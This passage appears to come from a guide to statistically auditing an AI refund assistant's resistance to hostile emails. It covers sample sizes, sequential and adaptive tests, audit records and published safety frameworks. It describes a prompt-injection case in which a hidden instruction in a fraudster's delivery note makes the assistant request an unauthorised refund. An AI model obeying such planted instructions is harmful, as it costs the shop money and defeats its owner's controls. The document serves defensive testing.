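Suppose the auditor's 1,800 emails are 90 attacks in 20 versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 1,800 emails provide about as much information as 620 independent ones. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 in 208 instead of 1 in 600. If ρ is 1, the emails provide only as much information as 90 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 31. Kaur warns that using this effective sample size in the ordinary formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

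The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every version of every attack had the same result. They need an estimate from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, or a cautious guess. Writing more distinct attacks avoids most of the problem. With 20 versions of each attack and a ρ of 0.1, establishing the 1 in 600 limit takes about 5,200 emails, compared with 1,796 if every email is a different attack.

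Related questions also make scores on ordinary AI tests much less certain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for them made the standard error, which measures a score's uncertainty, 1.9 times as large on a maths test that repeats the same questions in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), so a factor of three means that nine questions carried about as much information as one independent question. For the same reason, the shop's auditor should not count one hostile email in three languages as three independent attacks.

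Sending the same email several times raises the same issue, and it can also leave unclear whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic scored 1,640 responses, five for each of 328 prompts, but reported that four *prompts* had led to a harmful result. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

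When testers learn from each attempt, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial. An expert who sends a hundred emails and adjusts each one after seeing the result of the last has run one trial. The owner's other limit is that at most 5% of persistent fraudsters succeed. A pass with no successful attacks therefore needs 59 testers who work separately and send 15 emails each.

A failed campaign is also weak evidence unless it would probably have succeeded against a bad system. Suppose a team breaks 90% of bad assistants and 10% of good ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a good assistant as with a bad one. If the team instead breaks 85% of good assistants, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a good one. To measure how often the team breaks bad assistants, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a run of the same procedure on a system with a known weakness.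 The shop could use an early version of the assistant that hackers have already fooled. Kaur notes that almost no AI developers report this rate.

### Several criteria at once

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a wrong pass, and the chance of at least one wrong pass grows with the number of tests. For 20 independent tests of systems exactly at their limits, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

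The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of tests. If the shop wants a separate pass at a 1% limit for each of the 36 combinations of channel, goal and language in the auditor's grid, each test has an error level of 0.05 ÷ 36, or 0.14%. Each combination then needs 655 clean emails instead of 299, for a total of 23,580. The 20 emails per combination in the original plan are enough to look for obvious weaknesses, but a clean result for one combination only shows that its rate is below about 14%.

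The correction makes it harder for good systems to pass. Patra and Jha simulated a search for effects in 20 outcomes. When no effect existed, the correction reduced the chance of a false finding from 64% to 5%. But when three effects were real, they found an average of 1.3 with the correction, compared with 2.4 without it.

Schweighofer and colleagues call for a family-wise error level, which limits the chance of even one wrong pass across all the requirements. This is right if a reader may rely on any of the passes separately. The correction isn't needed if the audit gives only one overall pass, which requires meeting every criterion. A system that falls short on one criterion still has to pass the test for it, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Extra criteria then mainly increase the risk of withholding a pass from a good system.

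The reverse problem arises when a client needs only one pass out of many audits. If an assistant is exactly at the limit, a client who commissions ten audits of it has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to show to buyers. The auditor should therefore ask about earlier audits of the same system and report them.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the auditor plans 299 emails at a 1% limit and one of them succeeds. The client suggests continuing to 473, where one success is allowed, and if necessary to 628, where two are. Each test is valid if the auditor chose it in advance. But extending the test after a failure gives an assistant exactly at the limit more chances to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6% with the first extension and 9.3% with the second.

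Checking results more often during a study makes false positives more likely. Patra and Jha simulated studies of a reading app that had no effect. When researchers in the simulation checked the results up to 100 times and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 5%, they wrongly found an effect in 37.6% of studies, compared with 5.1% when they checked only once at the end.

Some advice on testing language models encourages this kind of stopping. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and proposes sampling only until they do. That can save money when failures are common. But if an attack works once in 600 attempts, there is a 92% chance that none of the first 50 will succeed, in which case the estimated failure rate will look stable at zero and the tester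 will stop.

Stopping early because of bad results is much safer. If the plan allows no successes, the auditor can stop at the first one, since more emails can't turn the result into a pass. The FDA lets its inspectors do this too, but points out that they then learn less about how common the problem is.

An auditor who wants to give the assistant a second chance to pass can include it in the test plan. For a 1% limit, the rule could be to pass the assistant after 368 emails with no successful attacks, or after 555 with at most one. Each step has an error level of 2.5%, so the total stays within 5%.

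### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An auditor who can't predict when testing will end, and so can't rely on planned checks, can use a statistical test that works like a bet. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the balance ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every email, stop at any time, and reject the null hypothesis if the balance has reached €20, with an error level of at most 5%. The running balance is called an *e-process*.

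For the refund assistant, the null hypothesis is again a rate of at least 1 in 600. Suppose the auditor bets that the true rate is 1 in 6,000. Each email that fails multiplies the balance by the ratio of its probabilities under the two rates:

(1 − 1/6,000) ÷ (1 − 1/600) ≈ 1.0015

Each successful email multiplies the balance by (1/6,000) ÷ (1/600), or 0.1. If no email succeeds, the balance reaches €20 after 1,996 emails, 200 more than in the fixed plan. One success adds about 1,530 emails to that total, but the auditor can keep testing without breaking any rule.

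This flexibility makes the test slower to reach a conclusion. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the betting method raised a false alarm in only 2.2% of studies. But when the app worked, the method had detected the effect in just 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 pupils, compared with 52% for a test planned for exactly that size.

### Audits that search for weak spots

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to auditors who choose each test case after seeing earlier results. A good auditor who finds a weakness will look for more cases like it, so the results are a poor measure of the system's average performance. The method therefore tests for a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system performs below the requirement.

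They set up two opposed hypotheses and bet against both:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found a weakness.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's way of searching will lead to a failure mode within a budget of m test cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

In each round, the auditor picks a group of inputs where the system looks weak, draws a case from it, scores the system's response and updates the bets. Suppose the system has to resist 90% of attacks, and the auditor bets that it resists only 70% in the chosen group. Each successful attack multiplies the auditor's balance by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so three in a row raise it from €1 to €27 and end the audit.

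The second bet starts only when the auditor reaches case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance before then, because a search that is about to find a weakness can have the same record as one that never will. If the auditor then bets that the system resists 98% of attacks, each failed attack multiplies the balance by 0.98 ÷ 0.9, and 36 in a row are enough for a pass. The auditor can run both bets at the 5% level without a Bonferroni correction because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

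The researchers first tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated answers from a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. An automated auditor that had to learn where to look needed more questions, but did much better than auditors who had fixed their sampling in advance. Those auditors often passed the system despite its weakness. Under the method's rules, these passes were correct because the auditors' searches had not led to a failure mode.

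The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, which would have met the 83% requirement, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the most adaptive version of the method detected the failure most often. It adjusts its bets as it learns and spreads them over different starting points in case the auditor takes a while to find a weak category.

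A pass shows that the whole system is robust only if the auditor is strong enough to eventually find any failure mode that exists, and even then the proof holds only as the budget grows without limit. The auditor also has to sample cases from the chosen group as they occur in real use. If the auditor writes the cases or generates them with a language model, the conclusion applies to that artificial mix.

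The minimum size of a failure mode is a bigger problem for security. A trick that works in one hostile email out of a thousand is too rare to count as a failure mode when the minimum is 5%, but fraudsters who discover it will use it every time. Neither experiment involved attackers, and both had requirements of around 85%. The method can still prove a serious weakness quickly, but a pass at 1 in 600 would take about 2,000 clean emails, as in the simpler bet above. The researchers mention audits with as few as 20 cases, but that doesn't justify passing a payment system after 20 emails.

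### When to report "not shown"

Some of the audits in these experiments ended without rejecting either hypothesis. An ordinary test can end the same way, because a result too weak for a pass doesn't prove that the system falls short. To report a fail, the auditor needs a result so bad that a system exactly at the limit would rarely produce it. With 1,796 emails, a limit of 1 in 600 and a 5% error level for each verdict, the results divide as follows.

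| Unauthorised refunds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Not shown |
| 7 or more | Fail |

Three refunds in 1,796 emails gives a measured rate of almost exactly 1 in 600. The true rate could easily be on either side of the limit, so calling the result a pass or a fail would be a guess.

"Not shown" is also the right verdict if no attack succeeded but the test was too small, the attacks were too closely related, or the testers couldn't break the positive control. An auditor can tell whether the test is too small before sending any emails, by checking whether a perfect score would be enough for a pass.

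Other fields also recognise an inconclusive verdict. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard on judging whether something meets specified requirements, allows for an inconclusive result but gives no rules for what to do next. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance, *Inconclusive assessment*, advises assessors to describe the main sources of uncertainty, mention what further data could reduce that uncertainty, and avoid wording that hints at a conclusion.

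Neither "not shown" nor "fail" justifies the shop letting the assistant issue refunds without approval. After a fail, though, the developer has to improve the assistant, while a larger test might be enough after "not shown". Even then, the developer should fix the flaw behind any attack that worked.

The same results may also support a weaker claim. With one unauthorised refund in 1,796 emails, the upper bound is about 1 in 379. This exceeds the 1 in 600 limit but meets the 1 in 240 limit, which applies to 2,400 hostile emails a year if an employee stops 90% of the bad refunds. The auditor could report: "We have not shown that the assistant is safe to issue refunds without approval. It meets the limit for use with approval. A new test of use without approval would need 2,845 emails if one unauthorised refund is allowed."

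## Writing down the justification and reviewing it

Suppose the shop keeps an employee approving every refund and asks for an audit on that basis. The auditor now has a reason for each choice in the test, and must write those reasons down before sending the first email so that others can check them. The record must also give the date of each choice and the events that would make it out of date.

### The completed record

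The auditor starts testing on 5 October 2026. By then, the record looks like this.

| Choice | Value | Source | Fixed on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security claim | An outsider's email can only rarely make the assistant request an unauthorised refund | Owner's decision, using the shop's refund rules | 1 September | The assistant gains another power, such as changing delivery addresses |
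| Threat model | The attacker can email the shop and knows only public information | Access records; testers asked for the instructions and didn't get them | 3 September | Someone publishes the instructions |
| Metric | Hostile emails that lead to an unauthorised refund request ÷ all hostile emails sent | The claim; the payment system logs every request | 3 September | The assistant starts issuing refunds without approval |
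| Tolerated loss | One unauthorised refund a year | The owner, who bears the loss | 7 September | Attackers find a way to take other customers' refunds |
| Hostile emails | 2,400 a year | Upper end of the experts' estimates | 14 September | The shop counts more than 200 in a month |
| Employee's check | Stops 90% of bad requests | The employee stopped 180 of 200 planted requests | 21 September | A new employee or a heavier workload |
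| Limit | 1 in 240 | Calculated from the three rows above | 22 September | A change in any of those three rows |
| Attacks | 718 different emails, 19 or 20 for each combination of channel, goal and language | The auditor's grid of 36 combinations | 25 September | A new kind of attack |
| Testers | Proficient, with a week each to practise on a copy of the assistant | Attack-potential rating of "basic" | 25 September | The owner wants protection against stronger attackers |
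| Settings | Live model version and instructions, temperature 0.7, all tools and filters on | Live configuration | 28 September | Any update |
| Decision rule | Pass if none of the 718 emails succeeds | Sample-size formula with a 5% error level, which is a convention | 28 September | The owner wants more confidence |

The testers use the copy to adapt their attacks, then send each finished email to the test system once, so no email in the scored run depends on the result of another. The owner's separate limit on persistent fraudsters needs its own record, because the test for it counts testers instead of emails.

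Some of these sources are better than others. The temperature comes from a configuration file that anyone at the shop can open, while the 5% error level is only a custom, as the auditor notes in the record. The auditor should also record the options they rejected. For example, planning for 600 hostile emails a year instead of 2,400 would have given a limit of 1 in 60, which is much easier to meet, so a reader will want to know why the auditor chose the higher number.

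*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, recommends documenting an audit well enough for another auditor to repeat it. It also recommends pre-registration, a practice from science in which researchers record their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. The refund auditor can do this easily by sending the finished record to the owner and to someone outside the project on 28 September, so that nobody can change the limit unnoticed in October.

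### The verdict

One of the 718 emails succeeds. It refers to an order with a delivery note that the fraudster wrote, and a hidden instruction in the note makes the assistant request a refund.

The observed rate is 1 in 718, or 0.14%, which is a third of the limit of 0.42%. But the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.66%, or 1 in 152. An assistant whose true rate is exactly at the limit would do at least this well in 20% of tests. The auditor could write: "The test did not show that the assistant meets the limit. One of 718 hostile emails led to an unauthorised refund request. The true rate could be as high as 0.66%, and the limit is 0.42%."

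The developer may suggest sending more emails. If the auditor had planned to send 1,137 and allow one success, this result would still have allowed a pass. Sending another 419 now would reach the same total, but any unplanned extension makes a wrong pass more likely. The auditor needed to include a rule for extending the test in the September record. For example, the rule could have been to pass the assistant after 884 emails with no successes, or after 1,335 with at most one. A pass with no successes would then have taken 166 more emails than under the original plan.

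In any case, the developer should fix the weakness in how the assistant handles delivery notes. The auditor then has to start over with a new decision rule and new emails. The new emails should include other attacks through delivery notes, since the developer has now seen the one that worked.

The result is still of some use to the owner. If the true rate is no higher than 1 in 152 and the employee stops 90% of bad requests, the shop can expect at most one loss a year from about 1,500 hostile emails. That isn't a pass, because the limit in the record was for 2,400. The estimate also assumes that fraudsters don't learn the delivery-note trick and start using it in every email.

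### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer who took no part in the audit can review the file in this order. The first few questions take minutes to answer, and a bad answer to one of them may make the rest unnecessary.

1. *When did the auditor fix the limit?* The reviewer compares the dates in the record with the log of the first test. If the limit has no date, or a date after the first results, the auditor may have chosen it to produce the verdict. Old drafts are useful here. A limit that went from 1 in 240 to 1 in 60 in the week testing ended needs a very good explanation.

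2. *Does the metric count the event in the claim?* A file about refunds is weak if it counts sentences in the assistant's replies.

3. *Do the cited sources contain the numbers?* The reviewer repeats the citation check. A common warning sign is a specific number next to a clause that has none, such as "1%" next to Article 15 of the AI Act.

4. *Who supplied the estimates, and who pays them?* The file should show the limit with and without the estimate of any expert paid by the developer. The same question applies to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees.

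5. *Who accepted the loss?* The justification is weak if the developer accepted a loss that would fall on the shop, or the shop accepted one that would fall on its customers.

6. *Do the attacks fit the threat?* A good score on a benchmark for another threat is weak evidence. An assistant could refuse every request for help with making a weapon and still pay out on a forged approval from a manager.

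7. *Does the verdict follow from the counts?* The reviewer recalculates it from the number of tests and successes. A percentage without those counts is a bad sign, and so is a test so small that even a perfect score couldn't have justified a pass.

8. *Would the verdict change if the least certain input were worse?* The reviewer moves that input to the bad end of its plausible range and recalculates the limit.

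The last question reveals a weakness in the refund record. The limit of 1 in 240 assumes that the employee misses 10% of bad requests, because they missed 20 of the 200 planted ones, but the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 14%. Using that bound would tighten the limit to about 1 in 340 and raise the number of emails needed for a pass, with no successful attacks, from 718 to about 1,020. The assistant didn't pass anyway, but if all 718 attacks had failed, the reviewer would have had good reason to question the pass.

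### Reviewing a published example

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) is a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI for checking repeatedly whether an AI system still meets its requirements. It requires pass thresholds to be justified by the system's intended use and the setting in which it runs, with a reference to its risk classification. Whoever designs the measurement must also identify the sources of uncertainty, including any AI inside the testing tool.

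An annex applies the method to an invented assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that it leaks personal data such as names and phone numbers. The assistant passes if a scanner detects personal data in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries, and the scanner detects it in 0.3%.

The 0.5% threshold came from the engineering team, which documented that a leak rate below it was an acceptable risk. The annex includes no calculation to support that judgment, no reference to a risk classification, and no mention of asking the customers whose data would leak.

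According to the annex, a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools can raise false alarms. False alarms are a reason to correct the measured rate for the scanner's errors, but not to accept real leaks. The scanner relies partly on an AI model, for which the annex gives no error rates. If the scanner raised no false alarms but found only half the leaks, the assistant's true rate would be 0.6%, which is over the limit.

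The annex also leaves out the number of outputs and log entries. If the 0.3% was three in 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.77% and the verdict should be "not shown". If it was 30 in 10,000, the bound is about 0.41% and the pass is justified. Counting log entries together with outputs would also let the developer lower the rate by logging more harmless events.

ETSI wrote the non-binding annex to illustrate the documentation. It does this quite well, since a reader can find most of these problems in a few minutes.

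### What AI developers publish

Major AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. Researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the point, and 100% means it is exemplary. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

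The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. Four of the criteria are close to the subject of an audit file.

| What the researchers looked for | Best score |
|---|---|
| Proof that security measures, such as those against theft of the model, meet their thresholds | 50% |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their thresholds | 25% |
| A numerical threshold for safeguards against misuse | 10% |
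| Reasons why meeting the thresholds would keep the remaining risk tolerable | 50% |

Amazon got the 50% for security because it verifies some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on that criterion. The researchers looked for a numerical threshold such as "jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time", but no company had one.

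The scores reflect what outsiders can check, not how safe the companies are. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with strict internal limits could score badly. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a very lax number. Some of the frameworks are now old. For example, the researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

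The researchers could compare two versions of some frameworks, and they found that a few commitments had become vaguer. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the next version mentioned only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether the company had learned that the number was wrong or wanted more discretion. Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it explained its reasoning at length.

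### Reasons for not publishing thresholds

Developers have several possible reasons for keeping thresholds vague or private. One is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against future models. Detailed commitments can also create legal liability, since under California's SB-53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential.

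Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but an attacker learns little from a limit on how often attacks may succeed. A company unsure what limit to set can publish a provisional number with a date and a list of what would change it, as in the refund record. Liability is a stronger reason to avoid publishing numbers, because a missed 1% limit is easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Fines for broken promises can therefore encourage companies to make vague promises unless the law also requires numbers.

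Competition is also a problem, and no company can solve it alone. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them. If every company has such a clause, one company lowering its standard can lead all the others to lower theirs. An auditor can at least keep the original limit in the report and show how far the company has moved from it.

### Who writes the criteria under the Digital Services Act

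A law can require an audit and still let the audited company choose the benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the detailed rules for yearly audits under the Digital Services Act base the criteria on the benchmarks that a platform's management uses to judge its compliance. The auditor can't replace them, but can attach a comment to a positive conclusion. Many audit firms and platforms had asked for this arrangement.

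Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose the metrics and success criteria, instead of having to validate the company's choices. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in strong auditors. They acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria yet exist that are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Until they do, different auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

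The first audits under the Digital Services Act already had this problem because, as Brown noted, firms had to develop their own technical criteria. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without clear standards, an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

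Letting platforms set their own benchmarks didn't lead to easy passes overall. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024) report in *From regulation to reality* that 18 of the 19 platforms received adverse or qualified opinions. All three work for KPMG, but readers can check the count against the published reports. The count doesn't show whether the platforms failed on how their algorithms behaved or on paperwork. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. It also counts the published benchmarks among the useful disclosures, since outsiders can now dispute them. Solarova and Pecher (2026) note that little is known about how effective these audits are.

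In the refund audit, the shop's owner decides how much loss to accept, and the auditor decides how to attack the assistant and count the results. This seems better than letting either party set all the criteria, because the owner can't make the test easier and the auditor can't accept losses on the shop's behalf.

### When to reopen the justification

ETSI's specification separates approval of the method from approval of the results. Stakeholders approve the method, including the metrics and thresholds, at the start and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. The tests run much more often: on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as falling performance or a security anomaly. If the results no longer meet the threshold, the system's conformity status has to be revoked or adjusted.

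This distinction saves the shop a lot of work, because many changes affect only the test or only the limit.

| Event | Repeat the test? | Recalculate the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Yes, with new attacks | No |
| New kind of attack that the grid doesn't cover | Yes | No |
| More than 200 hostile emails in a month | No | Yes |
| New employee or heavier workload | No | Yes, after planting more bad requests |
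| Refunds no longer need approval | Yes, counting payments | Yes, to 1 in 2,400 |

If only the limit changes, the auditor can compare it with the confidence bound from the existing test. Suppose the shop counts its hostile emails for a year and finds 1,200 instead of 2,400. The limit becomes 1 in 120, or 0.83%, and the old bound of 0.66% meets it, as long as the assistant hasn't changed. But if the owner declares after the test that 1,200 is a better guess, without counting, the owner is setting the limit after the result.

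ETSI doesn't define a "significant" change, and *Governance-as-Code* points out that the specification has no triggers specific to language models. The paper proposes five: shifts in the system's outputs, changes to the documents it draws on, edits to its prompt templates, changes to adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), and new capabilities. The mildest triggers lead to an automatic retest within four hours. More serious ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new capability requires a full reassessment. The paper doesn't explain why the limits are four and 48 hours.

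Its case study of an advisory chatbot shows why a new model shouldn't be the only trigger for reassessment. After three rebuilds of the document collection in six weeks, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed it. The team had also edited the prompt templates three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose their status when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how big a change has to be to count as material, and warn auditors not to overreact. A shop that rewords its instructions every week can't realistically run a test with more than a thousand new emails each time. It could rerun the old emails after small edits and save the full test for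 a new model, a new tool or a failure in the rerun.

Real losses should also trigger a review, but one loss isn't necessarily a sign that something is wrong. If the shop pays an average of one unauthorised refund a year, and these refunds occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given month is 8%. The chance of two or more in the same month is only about 0.3%, or about 4% for this happening at least once in a year. The shop could therefore reopen the file whenever it finds two unauthorised refunds in one month, and would rarely do so without cause. For this to work, someone has to check each month's refunds against the shop's rules, because neither the assistant nor the employee will have flagged a refund that fooled them both.
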